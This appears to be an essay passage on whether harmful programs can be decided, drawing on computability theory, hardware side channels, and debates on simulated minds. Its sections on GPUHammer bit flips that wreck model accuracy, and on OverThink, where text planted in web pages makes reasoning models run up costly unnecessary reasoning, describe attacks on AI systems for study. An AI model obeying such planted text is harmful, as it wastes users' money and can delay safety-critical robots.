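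Gas guarantees that no transaction runs forever. It does this without requiring anyone to reject a program in advance, but it cuts off useful programs that need more than the limit. It doesn't restrict what a program does with the gas it has, and transferring someone's savings to a thief takes very little computation. A stopped program's changes can be cancelled because they are all in the ledger. Cancelling them doesn't recover the electricity the computers used, and if a program had overwritten a disk elsewhere, stopping it afterwards wouldn't restore the data.

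The Linux kernel could also use a timer to stop programs that run for too long. But as the Linux news site LWN explains, an eBPF program may be holding a lock or another kernel resource when the timer runs out. If the kernel stopped the program without releasing its lock, other parts of the system could wait indefinitely. Rex, the alternative to eBPF that Jia, Qin and colleagues built, therefore combines a timer with code that releases whatever the program is holding.

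### The cost of always being right

Pérez-Acle proves that no checker can always find out what a program does within a time limit faster by reading its code than by running it.

Suppose a checker D receives a program and a budget of T steps, and always determines correctly whether the program performs a forbidden operation within that budget. Pérez-Acle constructs a program *d* that has access to its own code and does the following:

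1. Run D on *d* with budget T.
2. If D's verdict is "permitted", perform the forbidden operation. If it is "forbidden", halt without performing it.

Any answer D returned early enough for *d* to act on within T steps would be wrong. Since D is always right, it must take too long for *d* to act within that limit.

D may not need the whole budget, because it may run more slowly inside *d* than on its own. On a standard model of a computer with random-access memory, the slowdown is at most a constant factor, so for large budgets D must spend at least a fixed fraction of T on this program. For example, if the slowdown is a factor of ten, the budget is a million steps, and D needs only 10,000 steps, then *d* would get the verdict by about step 100,000 and could still do the opposite within the budget.

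The program *d* can be short because it contains T only as a number, and a trillion takes just 40 bits to write. So a checker can't be fast on all short programs.

The same construction works for the combined property from earlier, where exceeding the budget is also harmful. If D quickly classifies *d* as safe, *d* overwrites the disk. If D quickly classifies *d* as harmful, *d* halts within the budget without doing anything. So a checker that must be right about every program can do little better than run the program until the budget runs out.

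Pérez-Acle also tested this on eight checkers, writing a program against each one at eight budgets from 8 to 1,024 steps. The checker that ran the program for the whole budget was right every time, while the other seven were always wrong. Those seven included one that ran the program for half the budget, one that searched the code for the forbidden operation, and one that flipped a coin.

The theorem also shows why the finite memory of real computers doesn't help much. A program with *m* bits of memory, including its current position in the code, must halt or start repeating itself within 2ᵐ steps, so whether it ever performs a forbidden operation is decidable. But for some of these programs, a checker that is always correct needs on the order of 2ᵐ steps. For 100 bits, that is about 10³⁰ steps, or 40 trillion years at a billion steps per second.

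These lower limits don't restrict how fast a checker can be on average, and they apply only to checkers that are right about every program, which excludes those that may reject safe ones. The eBPF verifier can finish in a fraction of a second because it can reject any program that it can't trace to the end, including one built to make its verdict wrong.

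## The view that harm lies in the physical machine

On real hardware, an instruction takes time and power that can depend on the data, and it can disturb nearby parts of a chip. Checkers that analyze a program's code or run it in a sandbox usually model only the effects listed in the processor's manual. Because of the other effects, the same program can be harmless on one computer and harmful on another. On this view, harm is a relation between a program, the machine that runs it and the machine's surroundings, so one cannot define the set of harmful programs without specifying the hardware.

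The evidence comes mostly from computer security, where researchers measure these effects on real equipment.

### Two loops with the same function

Most computers use DRAM as their main memory, which stores each bit as an electric charge in a tiny cell. The cells lie in rows, and their charge leaks away, so the memory refreshes every row many times a second. To read from a row, the memory first opens it by raising the voltage on a wire that runs along it. Kim, Daly and colleagues (2014), in *Flipping Bits in Memory Without Accessing Them*, showed that repeatedly opening a row makes some cells in nearby rows leak faster. If a cell loses too much charge before the next refresh, its bit flips. Engineers call this effect Rowhammer.

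Kim and colleagues compared two short programs on the same memory module. Both are endless loops that only read from memory. One alternates between two rows, which forces the memory to keep opening and closing them. The other reads from a single row, which can stay open. The two-row loop flipped thousands of bits on each of three Intel processors, and the one-row loop flipped none.

Neither loop halts, so both compute the function that is undefined everywhere and have the same extensional properties. They also have the same trace in the sense of Amer and colleagues, because neither sends a message, writes a file or calls the operating system. Even under Asperti's finer grouping they belong together, since neither has a halting run whose resource use could differ. But one of them can corrupt another program's data.

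How much damage the two-row loop does depends on the computer. Kim and colleagues ran it once with the memory full of zeros and once with it full of ones. Over both tests, it flipped 22,871 bits with an Intel Haswell processor and 16,117 with an older Intel Sandy Bridge, but only 59 with an AMD Piledriver, which accessed the memory about half as fast. The damage also depends on the memory module. Using special test equipment, they produced errors in 110 of 129 modules, including all those made in 2012 or 2013.

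Kim and colleagues ran the loops in a modified test environment and left it to later work to show that someone could take over a computer this way. Others have since shown this, and Mutlu and Kim, in *RowHammer*, describe the effect as perhaps the first circuit-level failure to cause a practical and widespread security vulnerability.

### What a relation changes

H(*p*, *m*, *s*) means that program *p* does harm when it runs on machine *m* in surroundings *s*. The surroundings include other programs that share the memory, people who can time the machine's responses, and whoever pays for the electricity. Each choice of *m* and *s* determines a set of programs that do harm, and a different machine may give a different set. The two-row loop belongs to the set for a susceptible module that holds other people's data, but not to the set for a module without the fault.

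Rice's theorem is about sets of programs, so we have to choose a machine and its surroundings before we can ask whether the theorem covers physical harm. The theorem doesn't cover harm on a machine with a susceptible module, because swapping one loop for the other changes whether the program does harm.

Alfonseca and colleagues' reduction may still show that the question is undecidable if the two-row loop replaces their harmful instruction. The reduction requires a computer with unlimited memory and a simulation that disturbs nothing itself, and both are assumptions about the hardware.

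Physical harm is also hard to predict because it can depend on the hardware as well as the code. The two-row loop has only a few instructions, and anyone can work out which ones it will execute at every step. But whether it flips bits depends on how well the factory insulated the memory cells from each other. Even a device that solved the halting problem couldn't determine that from the code.

Some harms depend less on the hardware. If a program returns working instructions for making a nerve agent, it hardly matters which processor produced them.

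### Bit flips in AI models

Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025), in *GPUHammer*, looked for Rowhammer errors on GPUs, the processors that do most of the computation for AI. They tested three NVIDIA GPUs the same way, for 30 hours on each of four sections of memory per GPU. They found eight bit flips on an RTX A6000 and none on an A100 or an RTX 3080. They couldn't establish why the results differed. The A100 uses a different type of memory with built-in error correction, which may have hidden some flips, and the RTX 3080's memory chips may be more resistant.

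They then used the flips to damage five image-recognition models. Such a model consists largely of numbers called weights, which these versions stored in 16 bits each. Some of the bits hold an exponent, which sets the size of the number. Changing the top exponent bit from 0 to 1 multiplies a typical weight by 2¹⁶, or 65,536, so a weight of 0.01 becomes about 655. One such flip reduced the accuracy of one model, ResNet50, from 80% to less than 0.1%, which is no better than guessing among the test's 1,000 categories. The other four models did about as badly.

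This figure is the worst result from 50 attempts, each of which moved the model so that the flip hit a different weight. But on average, eight attempts were enough to cut a model's accuracy by more than 99%. The flip's position within the weight mattered much more than the number of attempts. Two other flips hit bits that hold a weight's less significant digits and barely affected accuracy. The attack also required that the attacker's program share a GPU with the model and that the GPU's optional error correction be off.

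The attacker's program can return nothing unusual, so the damage doesn't show in its input-output function. The model's code and the copy of its weights on disk stay the same and still define the same function, but the GPU no longer computes that function. Even if someone proved that the model labels a certain photo correctly, which is an extensional property, the GPU could still label it wrongly, because the proof assumes an ideal machine whose memory changes only when a program writes to it.

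A year later, Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *GPUThor*, produced far more flips on four NVIDIA GPUs of the same generation, using a more effective pattern of memory accesses:

| GPU | Bit flips per gigabyte |
|---|---|
| RTX A4000 | 72,768 |
| RTX A4500 | 75,024 |
| RTX A6000 | 114,488 |
| RTX A5000 | 377,552 |

The A5000 had about five times as many bit flips as the A4000. The 2025 tests had found the equivalent of 16 per gigabyte on the A6000, so a different program made the same model of GPU look about 7,000 times more vulnerable. The clean results for the A100 and RTX 3080 are therefore less reassuring, because they show only that one set of access patterns didn't flip any visible bits.

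The newer results also changed the advice about error correction. Error correction repairs single flipped bits, and all eight flips in the 2025 tests were single, so NVIDIA recommended switching it on. But it can only detect, not repair, two flips in the same small block of memory, and it may miss three. With error correction off, Lin and colleagues found 387 double flips and two triple flips across the four GPUs. With error correction on, they caused about one uncorrectable error an hour on an A6000, and each error made the GPU unusable until someone reset it. They also showed that a user without special permissions could take control of the system despite error correction.

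### Time that depends on a secret

Programs can also do harm by revealing information through a *side channel*, a physical or timing effect of a computation that carries information its outputs don't. Kocher (1996), in *Timing Attacks on Implementations of Diffie-Hellman, RSA, DSS, and Other Systems*, studied programs that encrypt or decrypt messages by raising a number to a secret power. A simple method performs an extra multiplication for every 1 in the binary form of the secret power. The time each multiplication takes also varies slightly with the numbers being multiplied.

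On a 120-MHz Pentium, one multiplication took 1,168 microseconds on average, with a standard deviation of only 12. Even so, with 250 timings of the whole calculation, Kocher's statistical test distinguished a correct guess about the next two bits of the secret from an incorrect one in about 88% of trials. The test tends to become more reliable as more bits are known, so an attacker could use it to recover the whole secret. The program returns the right answer every time, and its input-output function doesn't include how long the answer took.

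In *Remote Timing Attacks are Practical*, Brumley and Boneh (2003) showed that timing attacks work against web servers, which many people had thought were safe because they do so many things at once. They recovered a 1,024-bit private key from a server running OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, by sending it about 1.4 million queries over roughly two hours. Their attack also worked from another building, about half a mile and three routers away.

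One experiment by Brumley and Boneh separates what a program does from how the chip runs it. They compared the decryption of two groups of messages. The first group required about 14.3 million fewer instructions than the second and, as expected, took about 5.4 million fewer clock cycles. They then inserted six instructions that do nothing, which shifted the position of the later code in memory. The first group still required about 13.2 million fewer instructions, but it now took 1.3 million more cycles.

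The six instructions hardly changed the program's work, but they reversed the timing difference. Brumley and Boneh found no single cause. Two of the main factors do not appear in the program's list of instructions: how often the processor found data in its cache, a small store of fast memory, and how often it started work on instructions it turned out not to need.

Programmers try to prevent timing leaks by writing *constant-time* code, in which the secret doesn't affect which instructions run or which memory addresses they use. Kocher had warned that this would be hard to do across all types of computer, because compilers, caches and the timing of individual instructions can introduce variation. In *CacheBleed*, Yarom, Genkin and Heninger recovered 2,048-bit and 4,096-bit RSA encryption keys from OpenSSL code that had been written to be constant-time. The keys leaked because, on Intel's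 Sandy Bridge processors, two requests for the same part of the cache can delay each other. The attack required observing 16,000 uses of the key from a program on the same machine.

A program that always takes the same number of clock cycles can still take different amounts of time, because modern processors vary their clock speed to stay within limits on power and heat. Power use depends partly on the data, so the data can affect the clock speed. According to *Hertzbleed Attack*, a website by the researchers who discovered this leak, the same program can run at different speeds when computing 2022 + 23823 and 2022 + 24436.

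Wang, Paccagnella and colleagues (*Hertzbleed*, 2022) used the effect to recover complete keys over a network from two constant-time implementations of SIKE, an encryption method, in 36 and 89 hours. They confirmed the effect on several generations of Intel and AMD processors, and Intel states in its advisory that all its processors are affected. When they switched off the feature that lets a processor exceed its base speed, the clock stayed fixed and the leak disappeared. One setting could therefore determine whether the same program leaked on the same chip, although some computers may vary their speed even with the feature off.

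Cryptographers have since broken SIKE by other means, but the researchers later extended the attack to other encryption methods. They say on their website that ordinary users probably don't need to worry.

### Conversation topics in encrypted traffic

AI services have side channels too. Many chatbots send an answer a few words at a time, as the model generates it. Encryption hides the words from anyone watching the network, but not the size or timing of each message.

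McDonald and Bar Or (2025), in *Whisper Leak*, tested whether this is enough to reveal what a conversation is about. They asked 28 commercially available models whether money laundering is legal, in 100 different wordings, along with 11,716 questions on other subjects. They then trained programs to recognise the money-laundering conversations from encrypted traffic alone, and tested them on wordings that were not in the training data. The best score for each of the 28 models ranged from 71% to 100%, on a scale where a perfect classifier gets 100% and random guessing gets about 50%.

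Conversations about a particular sensitive topic are rare, so even at a low false-alarm rate, false alarms could outnumber correct detections. McDonald and Bar Or therefore estimated how an observer would do if only one conversation in 10,000 were about the target topic. For 17 of the 28 models, the observer could identify at least a fifth of the target conversations with no false alarms. They extrapolated this from a much smaller test and advise caution. They tried only one topic, and real traffic is more varied. On the other hand, they used only single questions, and longer conversations might reveal more.

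The input-output function of a chatbot includes the text of its answer but not how the service divides that text into messages. McDonald and Bar Or collected traffic from GPT-4o mini on Microsoft's service with and without random padding, which makes the size of each message less informative. Padding reduced the classifier's score from 97.5% to 92.9%, though a reader would notice no difference in the answers.

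How much a model leaks can depend as much on the company running it as on the model itself. In the 10,000-to-1 estimate, an observer who caught a fifth of the target conversations with GPT-4o mini would get no false alarms on OpenAI's own service, but on Microsoft's service only 1.5% of the alarms would be correct. The two services may differ in several ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cause, but it fits the view that a leak is a property of the whole system and not just the model.

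### Correct answers at a higher cost

Some AI models write out long reasoning before they answer. Companies often hide this reasoning from users but still charge for it by the token, which is a word or part of a word. *OverThink* (Kumar, Roh and colleagues, 2025) showed that text planted in a web page or document can make a model do a lot of unnecessary reasoning when it reads the page to answer a question. On SQuAD, a test of reading comprehension, the number of reasoning tokens rose up to 46-fold while the answers stayed correct. For AI agents that write code, the number rose more than tenfold.

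Kumar and colleagues list GPT-5.5 Pro, one of the most expensive models, at $270 per million output tokens. At that price, 1,000 tokens of reasoning would cost 27 cents, and 46 times as many would cost $12.42. The extra work also uses electricity and can delay other people's requests.

The input-output function includes the correct answer but not the reasoning. The user may not notice anything wrong either, especially on a free or fixed-price plan, because the company behind the application pays for the tokens. The same run could cost one company very little and ruin another, depending on its contract and how many such requests it receives. The harm also depends on which documents the model reads, even though the model hasn't changed.

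*CODE* (2026) extends this from chatbots to systems that search a collection of documents before answering. *Overthink-Triggered Slowdown Attacks on LVLM-Based Robotic Systems* (2026) extends it to robots controlled by models that process both images and text. Text in the robot's surroundings can trigger the extra reasoning. A delay that would only annoy a chatbot user could be dangerous in a moving machine, as on Fox's bus.

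### Effects of the steps and effects of the chip

Some of these effects follow from the steps a program takes, and one could find them by working through its instructions on paper. Others depend on the equipment, so reading the program alone would not reveal them.

| Effect | What the input-output function records | What it misses | What determines it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra multiplications for a secret key | The decrypted message | The number of steps | The program's steps |
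| Cache delays and changes in clock speed | The decrypted message | The time taken | The processor and its settings |
| Rowhammer bit flips | Nothing, if the program never halts | Damage to other data | The memory, the processor and the pattern of reads |
| Sizes of a chatbot's messages | The text of the answer | How the service divides it up | The steps of the service's software |
| Timing of a chatbot's messages | The text of the answer | When each part arrives | The hardware, its workload and the network |
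| Extra reasoning | The correct answer | The number of tokens | The steps of the model on that input |
| Energy and money spent on reasoning | The correct answer | The electricity used and the bill | The hardware and the price per token |

The arguments of computability theory apply most directly to effects that come from the program's steps. For example, whether a secret ever changes how many steps a program takes is undecidable, and the proof doesn't rely on any particular chip. But an extra multiplication reveals a secret only if someone can measure the delay, so even this leak depends partly on the program's surroundings.

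Following a program's instructions isn't enough to predict effects that come from the chip. Brumley and Boneh predicted from the decryption algorithm which group of messages would need fewer instructions, and confirmed this by counting, but they had to measure which group would take less time. For one of their two programs, a checker that only counts instructions would pick the wrong group as the faster one.

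### Circuits that use their surroundings

*The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) shows how far such dependence can go. It describes an attempt to evolve an oscillator, a circuit whose output rises and falls at a steady rate. A computer controlled a board with ten transistors and many programmable switches. It tried different switch settings, kept those that scored best, and combined or altered them to make new ones. It scored each setting by measuring, on the real board, how strong the output was and how close its frequency came to a target of 25,000 cycles per second.

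Ten of the 20 runs produced an oscillator within 1% of the target. Some circuits scored well without oscillating steadily. They picked up radio signals from nearby PCs and amplified them, using metal tracks on the circuit board as an aerial. The scoring system sampled the output for only two milliseconds, and the signals were steady enough over that time to pass.

The switch settings contain no reference to radio. A circuit with the same settings would have had no such signal to amplify in a room without PCs. Even the genuine oscillators depended on details that a circuit diagram would leave out. When the researchers replaced the transistors with nominally identical ones, the frequency changed by as much as 30%. Some oscillators stopped working when someone unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby workbench.

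The circuits harmed nobody, and they aren't ordinary computers. Engineers normally design digital chips so that each signal settles at 0 or 1 and small differences between transistors don't affect the result. This is why a program usually returns the same answer on two different computers. Bird and Layzell deliberately did without such restrictions, so their work doesn't show that ordinary software is this sensitive to a soldering iron. But it shows that a search that rewards measured results can come to rely on physical effects that nobody specified.

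### Adding physics to the trace

A natural reply is that a program's trace can include mathematical descriptions of physical effects. For Rowhammer, the trace could record each time the program opens a row of memory, and a rule could forbid opening any row more than N times between refreshes.

This turns a physical harm into an ordinary property of a run, which is decidable up to a fixed number of steps. If steps and memory are unlimited, the usual reduction shows that the property is undecidable, as long as the program can simulate a Turing machine slowly enough to stay within the limit.

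But the value of N has to come from measurements. The lowest number of accesses that caused an error in the 2014 tests was 139,000. On the A6000, Lin and colleagues measured a lowest threshold of about 12,300. A program that opened one row 50,000 times between refreshes would be well within the first limit and about four times over the second. A single number isn't enough for the A6000, because its memory also has a mechanism meant to protect rows next to those that a program opens often. The 2026 attack worked better partly because the researchers had found out when this protection takes effect.

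Researchers have successfully modelled some of the other effects. Wang and colleagues built a model of how data influences a processor's clock speed, which separates three effects. In an earlier experiment that Bird and Layzell describe, some evolved circuits stopped working when the researchers unplugged the oscilloscope they were observing them with. The oscilloscope had become part of the circuit because current was flowing through it. A simulation that included the oscilloscope as a simple resistance worked.

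Another of their simulations included all the stray electrical capacitance that the researchers expected in the board, but the simulated oscillators didn't oscillate. Bird and Layzell argue that this sort of failure is hard to avoid, because whoever writes a simulation has to choose in advance which parts of the environment can affect the device. They were studying how circuits develop new ways of sensing, but the same problem arises with harm. A trace can record clock speed only after someone has thought that clock speed might leak a secret.

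The reply is therefore convincing for effects that people have found and measured, but not for the rest. The main claim of the physical view also still stands, because a trace that includes bit flips or clock speeds describes a program on a particular kind of machine. A program that is safe according to the model for one computer may have to be checked again, with different numbers, before it runs on another.

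## The view that a computation can itself be the harm

A program that flips bits or leaks a key harms someone outside the program. Some writers argue that a program could also cause harm purely through what it computes, even if it runs in isolation and its output is harmless. Their main example is a simulation so detailed that it contains a mind that suffers.

### Simulated people

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI safety, described the problem in *Nonperson Predicates* (2008). An AI that deals with people has to predict what they will do, so it may look for the most accurate model of them. Yudkowsky argues that this model may be a simulation detailed enough to be a person. A detailed model of Yudkowsky would say it was conscious if asked, for much the same reason that he does. An AI may also test many hypotheses, so it could create millions or trillions of such people and delete each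 one when the model's predictions failed.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom called this *mind crime* in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. A summary on the discussion forum LessWrong describes it as moral harm that a mind design produces by its internal operation, particularly by containing sentient subprocesses. Models of people are one way this could happen, and the reference site Arbital also discusses AI systems whose own subsystems are sapient.

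Suppose one program returns 2*m*, and another simulates a person in agony, deletes the simulation and then returns 2*m*. The two programs compute the same function. They also have the same trace, because the simulation performs no action that anyone outside can observe. But if the simulation really contains a suffering person, only the second program does harm. Mind crime therefore fails the swap test, so it is intensional and Rice's theorem doesn't cover it. It is less clear whether the halting argument covers it, because the machine simulated in that argument might also contain a mind.

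Not everyone accepts that a simulation could contain a person. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Block (1981) imagines a computer that calculates the path of every particle in your body and uses the results to make a robot behave exactly as you would. Block thinks that when you would be doing philosophy, the computer is only calculating paths to mimic you. Block has similar doubts about computers that simulate a person's neurons or psychology, but admits that the argument is incomplete.

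These doubts don't show that running such a simulation is safe. In *The Interests of Digital Minds*, a text on Bostrom's website, two pest exterminators have sealed a building and are about to release poison. One hears what might be knocking from inside, and the other concludes from this uncertainty that they should start.

### Block's lookup table

The simulated person's behaviour never reaches the output of the second doubling program. Even someone who judges minds by behaviour alone could therefore accept that the two programs differ, because the person might cry out inside the simulation. Such a difference is harder to show when everything the person says appears in the output. Block's best-known example shows that programs can still differ in intelligence in that case, where intelligence means the possession of thought or reason.

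People can type only finitely many different conversations in an hour. Block imagines a team of programmers listing every such conversation in which one side's replies make sense. They might choose the replies that Block's Aunt Bertha would give. A simple machine then uses the list to talk to someone:

1. Find the conversations on the list that begin with everything typed so far.
2. Pick one of them and type its next sentence.

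The machine can reply sensibly to anything, but Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster" because the programmers did all the thinking when they wrote the list.

Nobody could build this machine, because its list would need about 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations on a rough estimate that Block discusses, more than the number of particles in the universe. Block replies that the example only has to be logically possible. The same reply works for the swap test, which allows programs of any size. One program could simulate Aunt Bertha for an hour of conversation, and another could look up exactly the replies that the simulation would give. The two programs compute the same function. If the simulation thinks and the table doesn't, thinking is intensional. Suffering is intensional too if a simulated aunt in pain would suffer while a table of her complaints would not.

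Replacing a simulation with a table doesn't necessarily prevent the harm, because someone has to fill in the table. If the programmers filled it in by simulating Aunt Bertha in every possible conversation, they would run far more simulations than a single conversation needs.

### The unfolding argument

A similar problem arises for scientific theories of consciousness. Some of these theories hold that a system is conscious if it has the right *causal structure*, meaning the way its parts affect each other. The best known is integrated information theory (IIT). Cutting a system into parts can reduce its power to constrain its own past and next states. IIT defines the system's *integrated information* as the loss from whichever possible cut does the least damage, and holds that a system with none is not conscious.

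In a *recurrent* network, signals can loop back to units they have already passed through. In a *feedforward* network, they travel in only one direction, so one can cut the first units off from the rest without losing anything. Feedforward networks therefore have no integrated information.

Doerig, Schurger and colleagues (2019), in *The Unfolding Argument*, conclude that theories of this kind are either false or unscientific. Their argument has four premises:

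1. The science of consciousness relies on physical measurements based on people's reports.
2. For every recurrent network, there is a feedforward network with the same input-output function, and vice versa.
3. No experiment can distinguish two systems with the same input-output function unless it measures what happens inside them.
4. Researchers can't assume from the start that some kind of brain activity indicates consciousness, because they are trying to find out how the two are related.

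Suppose surgeons replaced the part of your brain that processes sound with a feedforward implant that sent the same signals to the rest of the brain. You would still say that you could hear the rain. Any theory on which hearing requires recurrence is false if you do hear it, and no experiment could support the claim that you don't.

Doerig and colleagues also make the argument in the other direction. They take a feedforward network and insert a recurrent device with as much integrated information as they like. The device scrambles the signals passing through it, and further feedforward layers unscramble them. The network's outputs stay the same, but according to IIT the network is now highly conscious.

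The theorems that Doerig and colleagues cite for the second premise guarantee only a close approximation. He, Wu and colleagues (2026) give an exact example in *Same behavior, different mechanism*. Each of the four units in their recurrent network is either on or off. At every step, each unit computes whether an odd number of the other three are on, with some random errors. After two steps, the starting states of units 2, 3 and 4 have each affected unit 1 twice, so their effects cancel out. The only starting state that still affects unit 1 is its own, which it matches with a probability of about 57.8%.

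A feedforward chain in which each unit imperfectly copies the one before can match its input after two steps with exactly the same probability as the recurrent network. The recurrent network has 0.28 bits of integrated information and the chain has none. This match holds only at two steps, but He and colleagues prove that every such network has a feedforward copy for any fixed number of steps. The copy has a separate layer of units for each step, so *n* units running for T steps become *n*(T + 1) units. *Integrated Information Theory and Isomorphic Feed-Forward Philosophical Zombies* (2019) describes feedforward copies that are no larger than the original.

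He and colleagues also show that no number of trials that only set the input and read the output after two steps can distinguish the two networks. If an experimenter also records one interior unit, about 17 trials are enough to expect odds of 20 to 1 in favour of the right network. Anyone with a program's code can look inside it, so the main difficulty for a checker of mind crime is knowing whether such a difference matters to a mind, rather than finding it.

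### Replies from integrated information theory

Supporters of IIT had already accepted that two systems can behave alike while only one is conscious. *Consciousness* (2014) gives the example of a "perfect" zombie, a feedforward system that behaves like a human brain within a time limit. In *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness*, Albantakis (2025) says that whether a system is conscious depends on its causal structure, not its behaviour.

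Albantakis also objects that the unfolding argument ignores first-person experience. Healthy adults can check their reports against their own experience, a check that a feedforward copy producing the same words would lack. According to the blog post *A response to the unfolding argument* (2020), defenders of IIT think it is fair to use what we know about a human's internal structure when comparing a human with a black box.

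*First-person experience cannot rescue causal structure theories from the unfolding argument* (Herzog, Schurger and Doerig, 2022) replies that IIT separates consciousness from everything measurable. Experience would then have no effect on what people say, so their reports about it would be untrustworthy. But IIT takes its axioms from such reports, so accepting the theory would mean rejecting the reports it starts from.

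The dispute is mainly about what experiments can establish. Even if Doerig and colleagues are right about that, it doesn't follow that a feedforward copy of a suffering brain would suffer.

Under IIT, whether running a program is a mind crime would depend on the hardware, as the harm from Rowhammer does. Albantakis describes a model of a standard computer simulating a small integrated system, in which the computer's causal structure was fundamentally different from that of the system it simulated. If IIT is right, a perfect simulation of a person in pain might therefore involve no pain when run on an ordinary computer.

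### Organisation and behaviour

Doerig and colleagues favour *functionalist* theories, which explain consciousness by what a system does, regardless of its wiring. One example is global workspace theory, according to which information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it to many specialised processes. They sketch a feedforward network that also broadcasts information, and conclude that unfolding a network doesn't threaten this theory.

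In *When philosophical nuance matters*, Usher, Negro and colleagues (2023) reply that this conflates behaviourism with functionalism. Behaviourism identifies a mental state with a tendency to behave in certain ways. Functionalism identifies it by its causal relations to inputs, outputs and other mental states, so the algorithm that produces the behaviour matters. Block's table behaves like a person but uses a different algorithm.

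The unfolding argument would also count against functionalism. A lookup table could give the same answers as a brain with a global workspace without broadcasting anything. If experiments are limited to inputs and outputs, they can't distinguish the two, and global workspace theory faces the same objection as IIT. Usher and colleagues conclude that the argument proves too much. This is a strong objection, because claims about broadcasting are about what happens inside a system.

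The table below shows whether a conscious brain's replacement would also be conscious on each view.

| Replacement | Behaviourism | Functionalism | IIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup table with the same replies | Yes | No | No, if it has no feedback |
| Feedforward network with the same replies | Yes | Only if it keeps the right organisation | No |
| Detailed simulation on an ordinary computer | Yes | Yes, if it keeps the right organisation | Probably not in the same way |

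Mind crime is extensional only if a program's outward behaviour determines whether it contains a mind. Functionalism and integrated information theory (IIT) differ on whether a simulation can be conscious, but under both, mind crime is intensional, meaning that it depends on more than outward behaviour.

### A test that never clears a person

Yudkowsky asks for a *nonperson predicate*, a test that returns 1 for every program that is a person and may return either 0 or 1 for any other. The test doesn't have to classify every program correctly. A result of 0 means the program is definitely not a person, while 1 means only that it might be. A test that always returns 1 meets the definition but is useless, and Yudkowsky admitted he had no better one.

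Such a test can exist even if exact classification is impossible. It needs only a decidable set of programs that contains no people, and this set can leave out as many harmless programs as necessary. For example, suppose we knew that no computation of 1,000 steps or fewer could contain a person. The following test would then work for any program and input:

1. Run the program on the input for up to 1,000 steps.
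2. Return 0 if it has halted, and 1 if it hasn't.

The test always finishes and never clears a program that would simulate a person, however hard it is to classify longer runs. Butnaru, a commenter on LessWrong, points out that such a test must not itself commit mind crime, and this one meets that requirement. A checker that ran a suspicious program for longer might create the person it was meant to detect, and a sandbox, which can protect a disk, couldn't protect someone inside the simulation.

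If exact classification is impossible, every nonperson predicate must flag some harmless programs, since one that flagged none would classify every program correctly. The eBPF verifier likewise rejects some safe programs. But a useful predicate would also have to clear some complex programs, including acceptable models of humans, and the 1,000-step test would flag nearly all of these. According to the LessWrong summary, Yudkowsky is pessimistic about finding a good enough predicate in time.

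One can combine several predicates. LessWrong's page on nonperson predicates says that a program is safe to run, as far as creating people goes, if at least one trusted predicate returns 0. But it is hard to decide which predicates to trust. If IIT is right, "has no integrated information" is a valid reason to return 0. But a predicate based on this would also return 0 for a feedforward system that talked and acted exactly like a human, which some functionalists might consider a person. Someone who can't choose between the theories should therefore require a 0 from a predicate based on each of them.

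According to Yudkowsky, a nonperson predicate doesn't in theory require a full explanation of consciousness, only enough understanding to recognise when a process isn't conscious. But he suspects that in practice people can't resolve half of their confusion about consciousness without resolving the rest. Even a perfect nonperson predicate could miss some harm. A simulated dog isn't a person, so the predicate could clear it even if it were in pain.

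## Whether a program can run without doing harm

Most of the undecidability proofs so far use a program with two parts. The first part simulates an arbitrary machine and waits for it to halt, which may never happen. The second part's behavior determines whether the program is harmful. Alfonseca and colleagues, for example, use a program that simulates a machine and then hurts people. Such a proof works only if a program that waits forever gets a different verdict from one that finishes waiting and runs its second part. This requirement can be stated as a general condition and checked for each kind of harm.

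### The condition and its proof

Choose a machine and its surroundings, and let H be the set of programs that do harm there. A silent run is one in which a program computes but performs no observable action. H is undecidable if both of the following hold:

1. Every program that only runs silently forever is outside H.
2. Some program *b* is in H, and it stays in H after any finite silent delay, meaning any silent computation that we put in front of it and that eventually ends.

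To prove this, suppose an algorithm decides H. For any Turing machine M and input *i*, write a program W that silently simulates M on *i* and then runs *b*. If M halts on *i*, W behaves like *b* after a finite delay, so it is in H. If M never halts, W runs silently forever, so it is outside H. Deciding whether W is in H would therefore decide whether M halts on *i*, which no algorithm can do in general.

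The argument also works with the condition reversed. Suppose every endless silent run is in H and some program stays outside H after any finite silent delay. If we build W from that harmless program, W is harmful exactly when M never halts, so H is again undecidable.

Under the direct form, no method can confirm every harmless program without also approving a harmful one, because such a method could be used to confirm every case of not halting, which no method can do. Under the mirrored form, the same limit applies to confirming harmful programs.

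Every non-trivial extensional property satisfies one of the two forms of the condition. All programs that never halt compute the same function, so they all have the property or all lack it, and a finite delay doesn't change what a program computes. Rice's theorem is therefore a special case, as is Amer and colleagues' theorem for traces. But the condition doesn't require harm to depend only on a function or a trace.

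### Which harms meet the condition

Overwriting a disk meets the conditions of the direct form, because a program that runs forever without side effects never overwrites the disk, and a program that overwrites it after a delay still does so. Leaking a secret through the exact number of steps a program takes also meets them. A program that runs forever takes no longer for one secret than for another, and adding a delay that doesn't depend on the secret doesn't change the difference in step counts.

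A requirement to run in polynomial time meets the mirrored form. An endless run violates it, but a program that waits and then returns 0 satisfies it, however long the wait, because the wait is the same for every input. Energy use also meets the mirrored form if it is harmful only when it never ends.

If exceeding a fixed total energy budget counts as harm, an endless run is harmful, but so is any program that starts after a long enough delay. The verdict is then the same whether or not M halts, provided M runs for long enough. If harm counts only when it occurs before a deadline, a long enough delay makes every program harmless.

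| Kind of harm | Endless silent run | After a long silent delay | Form met | Decidable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Returning a dangerous answer | Harmless | Some programs stay harmful | Direct | No |
| Ever performing a forbidden action | Harmless | Some programs stay harmful | Direct | No |
| Leaking a secret through the number of steps | Harmless | Some programs stay harmful | Direct | No |
| Failing to run in polynomial time | Harmful | Some programs stay harmless | Mirrored | No |
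| Using energy forever | Harmful | Some programs stay harmless | Mirrored | No |
| Never performing a required action | Harmful | Some programs stay harmless | Mirrored | No |
| Exceeding a fixed total budget on a given input | Harmful | All are harmful | Neither | Yes |
| Performing a forbidden action before a deadline on a given input | Harmless | All are harmless | Neither | Yes |
| Disturbing hardware | Depends on the run | Some programs stay harmful | Neither, without a repair | No, if the repair works |
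| Simulating a mind that suffers | Depends on the run | Some programs stay harmful | Neither, without a repair | No, if the repair works |

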